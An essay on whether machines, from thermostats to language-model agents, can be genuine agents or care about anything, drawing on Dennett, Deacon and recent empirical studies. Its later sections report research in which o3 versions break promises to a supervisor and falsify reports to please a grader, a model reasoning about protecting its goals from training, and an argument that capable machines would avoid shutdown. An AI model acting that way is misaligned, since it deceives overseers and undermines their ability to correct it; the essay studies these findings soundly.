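In a computer, whether a part gets what it needs hardly depends on how well it works. Every circuit gets electricity whether or not it is doing anything useful, and a scheduler, the software that shares out processor time, keeps programs in an orderly queue. Dennett suspected that this is why people feel a computer could never care about anything. In his view, a computer has no need to care because its parts face no risks and have no chances to better themselves. He thought silicon itself was as suitable for caring as organic molecules.

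Neurons descend from single cells that survived on their own for about a billion years, and they still need energy and raw materials. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* (2013), Dennett used this to explain why brains are so adaptable. One of his examples is an experiment in which the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together. The areas of the brain that had represented the separate fingers soon shrank, which freed neurons for other work. After Merzenich removed the stitches, the areas returned to roughly their earlier size.

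Dennett's explanation begins with the neurons that lose their job when the two fingers start moving as one. An idle neuron receives less of the chemicals, such as dopamine, that adjust how neurons respond. Its receptors for those chemicals then start to disappear, which makes it harder for the neuron to find new work, and eventually it dies. It therefore does better to grow new branches and connect with whatever is active nearby. When thousands of neurons do this, the whole area takes on a new job without anything directing the change. A graphics chip, by contrast, stays fully powered while it has nothing to draw and waits for its next instruction.

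Later that year, in the Oxford talk *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, Dennett said the most important difference between brains and familiar computers is that neurons compete. Programs can contain contests too, but a central controller brings in the competitors, declares a winner and ends the contest. He thought the brain has no such controller, and that neurons only sometimes manage to cooperate. According to Kohn's review *Meme Streak*, Dennett draws the same contrast in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), between needy neurons and computer parts that have no interests of their own.

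Readers have doubted that neurons want anything. In *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggests that the brain may simply be balancing its workload. For comparison, a red-black tree, a branching structure programmers often use to store data, evens itself out whenever one branch grows much longer than the others. It seems to aim for balance, but it only follows local rules that don't involve the length of a branch. Another participant replies that bacteria eat the better of two nutrients first, and that neurons are far more complicated than bacteria. *Multiple drafts*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, objects instead that it is unclear how competing neurons could produce well-structured sentences, let alone a coherent personality.

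Those who doubt that neurons want anything have the stronger argument, at least in the monkey's case. A rule such as "when input falls, grow new branches" might cover everything the neurons do. If it does, then by Bennett's unity condition a desire for work would explain nothing more. Data centres also routinely move jobs to idle processors, and a processor that gets none comes to no harm, so flexibility is weak evidence that a system's parts need anything.

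### Deacon's charge that computers are parasites

Dennett took the argument further after reading *Incomplete Nature* by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. He told his Oxford audience that it was a very important book "even though I don't agree with it at all".

Deacon's criticism starts with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures how much information a message can carry from a sender to a receiver. The theory assumes that both already share a code. In a theory of the mind, something has to act as sender and receiver, and Dennett had always assumed that a computer could, much as a vending machine can stand in for a sales clerk. Deacon replies that computers are parasites. *Has Dennett undercut his own position* (2015) quotes Dennett's 2013 review, in which he writes that they depend on a user for their energy, upkeep and interpretation "and for their raison d'être".

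Dennett admitted that artificial intelligence researchers generally design systems without metabolism or self-repair. A chess program, for example, runs on power from the wall, and a technician handles repairs. He called this approach a gamble that researchers can understand thinking first and add metabolism and self-repair later. Deacon thinks it will fail because a system designed without them will have the wrong architecture for a mind. Dennett cited the brain as a reason to take this objection seriously, because he thought its adaptability came from cells that have to keep themselves alive.

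The blog post *Romantic science or something missing* (2014) reports that Dennett was "re-examining fundamental working assumptions" because of the book. His review divided thinkers about life and mind into an Enlightenment side, with Darwin, Turing and himself, and a Romantic side that includes Varela, Thompson, Haugeland, Searle and Fodor, so he was conceding something to a group that included many of his old opponents. *Has Dennett undercut his own position* treats this concession as fatal to his account of words as something like apps that run on brains, but the concession was limited. Dennett kept that account, and in *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* he says he still champions the view of the brain as a computer.

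Dennett and Deacon also differ on where the problem lies. In a comment on the Oxford talk, one reader asks why programmers could not put the competition into software. They could write a program made of many small processes that bid for processor time, and have it delete the ones that keep losing. Such a program would have the risks and opportunities in its internal economy that Dennett had found missing in 2008. It would not satisfy Deacon, because the machine would still get its power from a socket and its repairs from a technician. On Dennett's view, then, a programmer might be able to supply what computers lack, whereas on Deacon's somebody would have to build a different kind of machine.

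### Do needy parts make a needy whole?

Even if neurons struggle to survive, it does not follow that the brain they belong to cares about anything. In Oxford, Dennett compared the brain to a stock market, where traders earn their living by fighting over every penny. However much the traders have at stake, the market itself has no interest in whether prices rise or fall.

A conference talk called *Desire homuncularism* tries to close this gap. Dennett had built clever homunculi out of duller ones, and the talk proposes that complex desires about the world must likewise consist of simpler desires. Its simplest case comes from Deacon: two processes that would each soon run down alone last longer because they restrain each other. Deacon imagines a chemical reaction that also produces the pieces of a shell. The shell closes around the reaction and stops it before it uses up its materials, and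 if the shell breaks, the reaction starts again and makes a new one. This is a simpler form of the closure found in living cells.

The talk then contrasts a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation that replaces its accountant goes on pursuing profit, but a club's goals can change whenever somebody joins, because they come from what the members want. More exactly, they lie on the members' Pareto frontier, the set of options from which no switch would please one member without disappointing another. Suppose that the members of a walking club rate three outings out of ten:

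| Outing | Ann | Ben | Clara, who joins later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Walk to a pub | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Canal, for the birds | 3 | 3 | 9 |

While Ann and Ben are the only members, the canal is not worth considering because both would rather walk to the pub. Once Clara joins, giving up the canal would disappoint her, so the canal becomes one of the club's possible aims. *Desire homuncularism* holds that a genuine mind is like the club in that its parts constitute its goals rather than merely serving them.

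By this standard, Dennett's neurons look more like employees than members. He said that neurons use their dopamine to "buy" influence in their networks. A neuron that works for dopamine need not want anything that the person wants, just as an accountant who works for wages need not care about the firm's profit. The thesis requires someone's wish to see Lisbon to consist of the wants of individual cells, and neither Dennett nor the talk explains how it could.

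The talk's other argument extends Dennett's story about the enriched thermostat, whose goal stayed the same however many senses he gave it. *Desire homuncularism* suggests enriching the goal as well. A firm that wants only profit can fool itself by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, whereas anyone trying to fool the walking club would have to fool Ann about the mountain and Clara about the birds. Goals that come from many parts are therefore tied more firmly to the world. That seems right, but an engineer could get the same protection by checking one goal with twenty independent sensors, which need not want anything.

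The speaker applies this to AlphaGo, which has an elaborate model of go but a goal as thin as a thermostat's. That would explain why we doubt that it cares about winning. The speaker concludes, with "surprise and chagrin", that there may be some truth in the common feeling that machines cannot have minds because they are "just programmed" and "not alive". But the requirement is functional, concerning how the parts work together rather than what they are made of, so a non-biological system could in principle meet it.

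### Promises and counterfeit people

In *What Can We Do?*, his chapter in a 2019 collection of essays on artificial intelligence, Dennett argued that we should build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues, and that a robot, like Superman, is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. People rely on one another's promises partly because someone who breaks one can lose money, freedom or friends. It is hard to see what a robot would lose. Being locked up would not matter to a robot that has nowhere it needs to be, and dismantling it would not kill it if its owner had kept a copy of the software.

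This is a good reason to be wary of a machine's promises, but it confuses the penalties that make a promise easier to enforce with what makes it binding. A dying woman who promises to return a ring may be beyond any penalty, yet she is still bound by her word, and we may trust her because she cares about keeping it. Having needs may be part of what makes someone responsible, but much more is required. A dog has plenty to lose, but it cannot promise anything because it does not understand what it would be committing itself to.

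A thing can also have something to lose without being alive. A court can seize a company's assets if it breaks a contract, though no one supposes that the company suffers. A law could likewise require a robot to hold a deposit that a court could seize, and the robot's makers could destroy every copy of its software. The deposit would deter the robot only if its goals gave it some use for the money, which again raises the question of whether those goals are its own.

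By 2023 Dennett was more worried about machines that people mistake for persons. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, an essay in *The Atlantic* quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called such machines "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them on. The word "counterfeit" recalls the "pseudo" in "pseudoagents", but his complaint here is that people take these machines for persons, which nobody does with a thermostat. Like forged banknotes, they do harm because people accept them as real, so Dennett's warning would still hold if some later machine turned out to be a genuine agent of another kind.

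### A revision of the 1981 view?

If a machine had a steady power supply and no parts with needs of their own, but behaved just as a person would in every situation, Dennett's 1981 view would count it as a full believer, because the intentional stance would predict it as well as it predicts a person. The machine would presumably have desires too. Dennett's 2008 view seems to imply that it would not care about anything. Both views can be right only if caring is more than desiring, or if nobody could build such a machine.

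Dennett leaned towards the second answer. In Oxford he said that an economy of competing neurons may be "a prerequisite for truly creative, open ended intelligence". If so, needs explain how a brain can behave so flexibly, but they are not necessarily part of what it is to have a mind. He openly gave up only his 1978 picture of the parts, so it is fairer to say that he added detail to his 1981 view than that he abandoned it.

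This creates a problem for anyone who wants to use his later work against machines. If needs matter only because they produce flexibility, a machine that became equally flexible in some other way would meet every requirement of the 1981 view. Someone who thinks such a machine would still lack something, as *Desire homuncularism* suggests, has to reject the claim that successful prediction is all there is to having a mind.

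His last major statement on agency supports the same reading. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, complain that biologists treat cells as if they had purposes but deny that cells are "really agents with agendas". They think this caution has gone too far. Dennett had thought less of cells in *Kinds of Minds*, where he put them among the as-if agents, next to the thermostat. Levin and Dennett defend the higher status of cells by comparing them with machines, so the change is not a step towards Torley. They point out that engineers have had a practical science of goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s, and they urge biologists to catch up.

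Levin and Dennett also do not use life or need as the test of an agent. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), they set aside "irrelevant details of the materials or backstory of their construction" and consider the scale of a system's goals. A single cell keeps conditions steady in a space about the size of a cell, and it can remember and anticipate very little. Tissues, brains and anthills can pursue larger goals. Size alone is a poor guide, because the controller of a city's heating network regulates far more space than any cell does. Memory and anticipation must therefore matter more, and an artifact can have both. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that Levin and Dennett are careful not to say that such simple systems are conscious.

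### Needs without feeling

Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, as people do and rocks do not. *Desire homuncularism* connects moral standing with real caring. The talk argues that a system that really cares about something plausibly has interests, and with them "a proto-welfare", a simple way of being well or badly off. This connection would also explain why we tend to credit the same things with minds and moral standing. The talk adds that a system with something at stake is more likely to fight for its goals, whereas an indifferent one is easier to switch off. That is less certain, since the researcher Steve Omohundro, whom the talk cites here, argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to avoid being switched off.

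Dennett's example of athlete's foot shows why needs alone are not enough for moral standing. He called neurons "highly competent agents in a life-or-death struggle", but denied that they are conscious in any rich sense, joking that otherwise athlete's foot would be conscious too. The fungus that causes athlete's foot needs food and warmth and dies without them, but hardly anyone thinks that treating the infection wrongs the fungus. A robot that had to find its own power and rebuild its own parts would have similar needs. If it had only those needs, we would have no more reason to feel guilty about unplugging it than about treating athlete's foot.

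Some philosophers think that a being without feelings could still have moral standing. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can confer standing even on a being that cannot be well or badly off. In another paper, Mogensen argues that some beings with no capacity for consciousness can be well or badly off, provided that getting what one desires is good for one. Neither argument would support moral standing for the fungus, which has needs but no obvious autonomy or desires. They might support it for Dennett's survival robot, which makes plans that last a century and can give up the mission it was built for. If so, the robot's standing would come from those abilities, which it would have even if its power supply never ran out.

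## How current AI systems fare under these tests

The language-model agent is the artifact that most needs classifying in 2026. A language model is a program that engineers train to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. The industry calls it an "agent" once developers connect it to tools and let it run in a loop. A coding agent, for example, reads a request, edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again until it finishes, gets stuck or somebody stops it. Programmers use coding agents every day, whereas Dennett's enriched thermostat and survival robot were imaginary.

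### Believers and sceptics

Calling current AI systems agents does not make them genuine agents. Wong observes in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but never defends the assumption that such systems can act. A thermostat fits this definition, since it senses a temperature and moves a switch. Sceptics reply that talk of machines doing things is only a manner of speaking, as when we say that a volcano destroyed a village or a scarecrow frightened the birds.

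Philosophers of action usually ask how something a person does, such as raising an arm, differs from something that merely happens to them, such as a knee jerk. Wong points out that this question assumes the person can act. Nobody doubts that about healthy adults, but people dispute it about machines. We could investigate whether a machine can act the way a field biologist studies a new species, only by watching it and interacting with it. Or we could proceed like a physiologist, studying how clear examples of agents work inside and looking for the same organization elsewhere.

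Bennett's unity condition suits the field biologist, and the self-maintenance theory suits the physiologist. The physiologist's results depend heavily on the examples chosen at the start, and we can't determine which examples to choose by experimenting on language models. A physiologist who starts from human beings will look for reasoning and find at least something like it in a language model, while one who starts from bacteria will look for metabolism and find none.

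### Five dimensions of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), scores systems on five separate dimensions. One system can then be ahead of another on some dimensions and behind on others, without any need to decide which is more of an agent overall.

| Dimension | A first step | The fuller form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals to the system helps us predict it | It chooses actions by working out how good their outcomes would be |
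| Autonomy | It starts behaving without a prompt | It learns, and can develop goals that its designer did not give it |
| Effect on the world | It acts while a person supervises and corrects it | It acts on the physical world with no human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
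| Acting for reasons | It has beliefs, though these are not enough by themselves | It can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them |

Dung finds simple forms of the first three in all living things, including bacteria. ChatGPT did worse than a bacterium on two of them, because it did nothing until someone typed a prompt and could only produce text for a person to act on. A coding agent has a greater effect on the world because it runs commands itself, but it still normally waits for a request.

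Thermostats, which Dung does not discuss, do surprisingly well on the same dimensions. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature despite disturbances, starts the boiler without a prompt and warms a real room while everyone is out. Taken literally, the first steps on autonomy and effect on the world put it ahead of the original ChatGPT. This does not refute Dung, who does not offer these first steps as marks of agency in the full sense. But whatever separates a genuine agent from a thermostat must then be in the right-hand column or the last two rows.

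The philosopher Patrick Butlin bases his argument for machine agency on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries out actions and a procedure strengthens those that lead to reward. As Dung explains it, this training favours the greatest total reward over the greatest immediate reward. Suppose one move earns a point now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now but makes a three-point move possible. A well-trained program will choose the second, because it has learned that an outcome can be worth reaching for the sake of a later one. Butlin requires that the program learned this, which rules out the thermostat, because its engineer wired in the connection between the boiler and the warmth. Kenton and colleagues would often disagree with Butlin about the same program, because they ask whether it would adapt if the world changed now, not whether it learned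 in the past.

Some programs also learn a model of what each action would lead to and use it to choose what to do. Butlin holds that such a program acts for reasons, because it acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung replies that this is only the fuller form of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons also requires the ability to reflect on them. Dung's standard is closer to what Dennett meant by a fully fledged agent. A chess program that looks ahead can use the fact that a move wins a rook, but it cannot consider whether winning is worthwhile. Butlin still identifies something that a thermostat lacks and that an artifact can have without being alive or reflecting on anything.

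### A thermostat on the same scale as a coding agent

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper, proposes a single scale for old and new machines. It divides agency in general into nine elements and gives a system 1 for each element it fully has, ½ for each it partly has and 0 for each it lacks. The system's score is the average of these nine values.

| System | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
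| Thermostat | 22% | Not an agent |
| Chatbot without lasting memory | 33% | Not an agent |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | 39% | Agent working for someone |
| Program that learns a game by playing itself | 50% | Autonomous agent |
| Coding agent | 56% | Agent working for someone |

Whatever its score, a system counts as an agent only if it has, at least partly, each of five elements: lasting aims, perception of its situation, a choice among permitted actions, feedback that leads to revision, and an appraisal of how much the situation matters. The thermostat lacks only the last. To appraise a situation, a system must interpret the current input using something it has kept and weigh how much the situation matters, whereas a thermostat only checks whether one number is below another. The chatbot fails because it judges each conversation in isolation. The chat assistant gets half a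 mark for appraisal because what it remembers affects what it brings up and it weighs what a tool would do before using it. That half mark raises its average by about six percentage points and is the only reason its verdict differs from the chatbot's.

A difference this small is a weak basis for separating agents from everything else, especially since the marks are one theorist's judgments about typical systems. Another of the nine elements is an observable record of what the system did. This record is useful in a commercial product, but a hermit who left no trace would be just as much an agent. The scheme also leaves open whose goals a system pursues. An agent counts as autonomous if nobody holds a revocable authority over what it does, even if its goals came from outside.

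The requirement of appraisal is more useful than the scores because it identifies an ability that a thermostat lacks and engineers could add. Dennett's enriched thermostat would probably meet this requirement.

### From text to robots

Dennett added senses and abilities to his thermostat until its internal states fitted one particular room. Engineers have been doing something similar by connecting language models to robots.

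How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how much of the work other software does. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly. They can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot, or when they have simple tools for orientation. Newer models are substantially better at adjusting their strategies. Relying on a controller need not count against a model, since a person drinking from a glass does not choose which muscles to contract either.

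These results show that an artifact can be linked to its surroundings in various ways that work, though not yet reliably. They do not count against Searle's objection to robots, which never depended on how well robots performed.

### Ability and effort

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

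GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A system that acts at random scores 0. One that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

Researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025 in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated heights equally accurately during the tower task.

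Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, that a model's measuring skill would allow it to average 17, and that its towers actually average 16.4. These numbers are invented, but they show how the score works:

GD = (16.4 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.7.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped a little but did not close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each of them.

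Developers have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how fully a model of late 2026 uses its abilities. The definition is still useful, partly because it implies that even a perfect score is no sign of genuine agency. A simple machine such as a working thermostat would presumably score 1, since it uses every ability it has.

A low score may be more interesting, because it could reflect a second goal. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal they had stated in the prompt, but they mention that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. They compare this to people and animals, who trade off their current activity against saving energy. If that explains the skipped measurements, the models were balancing two goals, which a wall thermostat never does. But one goal came from the experimenters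 and the other from the developers, so neither would be the models' own.

### A goal that nobody chose

During reinforcement learning, an automatic process called a grader usually scores a model's answers. A model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims in more capable systems, because they may behave well to serve some other aim.

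Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two aims apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about the grader's preferences by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never describe how models behave, so a copy could not simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

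The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. The method identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, a result the researchers attribute to weak training.

Across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions' average preference for the grader's coding style rose over the training run. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests but smaller and mixed in the other two. Choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

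Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then got a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
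| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late version, and about twice as high for the early version. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

This experiment resembles the one that Kenton and colleagues proposed for finding agents. A thermostat fails their test because it does not adapt. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after learning something new about the grader. The researchers had to retrain it to give it the new belief, but they did not train it in the new behaviour.

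The results also fit Bennett's unity condition. Across the different copies, the late version used single or double quotes, and kept or broke a promise. These actions have little in common except that the model took each to be what the grader rewarded. The goal of earning that reward explains them all, which no simple rule about quotation marks or promises could do.

If machines borrowed all their goals from their makers, we should be able to say who had the late version of o3's goal of satisfying its grader first. OpenAI's engineers built the grader and wanted high scores, but as a sign that the model was solving problems properly. They did not intend it to break promises for the sake of a score. Their training did produce the goal, in the sense in which Adams says that evolution produced our thoughts, but a coin detector's states get their meaning from its owner in a different sense. Even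 if the goal is a malfunction, it differs from a coin detector's mistake in accepting a slug, because the detector is not looking for slugs, whereas the late version of o3 changed its methods to suit whatever it believed the grader would reward.

The evidence is limited because it comes from unfinished versions of one model, mainly in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another. However, they found it in other models too. In a test of coding style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. The same kind of training raised the average shift in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

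None of this shows that a model benefits from pleasing a grader. A bacterium can use the energy from sugar to repair itself, but a high score doesn't repair the computer that runs the model. A low score during training may lead to changes in the model, and a model might seek approval to avoid them. The experiment cannot distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. Even if a model did try to avoid being changed, we would still need a reason to think the change was bad for it.

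### Reasons, repairs and power cuts

The biggest difference between language models and older machines is that language models can put reasons into words, as Dennett thought the most advanced creatures did. In one example the researchers picked out, the late version of o3 represented considerations for and against breaking a promise. It recalled that OpenAI's leadership objects to broken commitments, considered what its grader would reward, and decided to make the promise and break it.

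A model's written reasoning does not always show why it acts, though. Højmark and colleagues warn that it often fails to match the action that follows. They also cite a finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This does not prove that models never act for reasons, since people also give reasons that did not motivate them, but it does mean that we cannot settle the question by asking the models.

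Language models do no better than thermostats on self-maintenance. A model is a set of numbers that can sit on a disk for years and then run exactly as before, and technicians replace the chips and pay for the electricity. Jaeger's verdict on algorithms therefore still applies to language models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that one model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future models, apparently to protect goals that it thinks its developers share. But a model could preserve its goals without rebuilding the parts it runs on.

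The table compares a language-model agent with a thermostat, a bacterium and a chess program that looks ahead. "Disputed" marks cells where philosophers or scientists give conflicting answers, or where the evidence is inconclusive.

| Proposed mark of a genuine agent | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich links to the world | No | Modest, mainly through chemical receptors | No, only to the board | Disputed: it uses tools and can steer robots, but Searle would see only symbols |
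| Behaviour that only a goal unifies | No | Disputed: a simple rule covers its swimming, but perhaps not everything it does | Yes | Yes, in many tasks |
| Goals of its own | No | Disputed: yes if staying alive sets its goals, though Dennett leaves this open | No, its programmers chose winning | Disputed: users set its tasks, but training can produce goals that nobody chose |
| Considering its reasons | No | No | No | Disputed: it can write reasons down, but they may not be what moves it |
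| Being alive | No | Yes | No | No |
| Self-maintenance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Having needs | No | Yes | No | No, since a power cut stops it without damaging it |
| Benefiting from success | No | Disputed: yes, unless only beings with feelings can benefit | No, unless ranking positions amounts to desiring | Disputed: only if it has desires and satisfying them is good for it |
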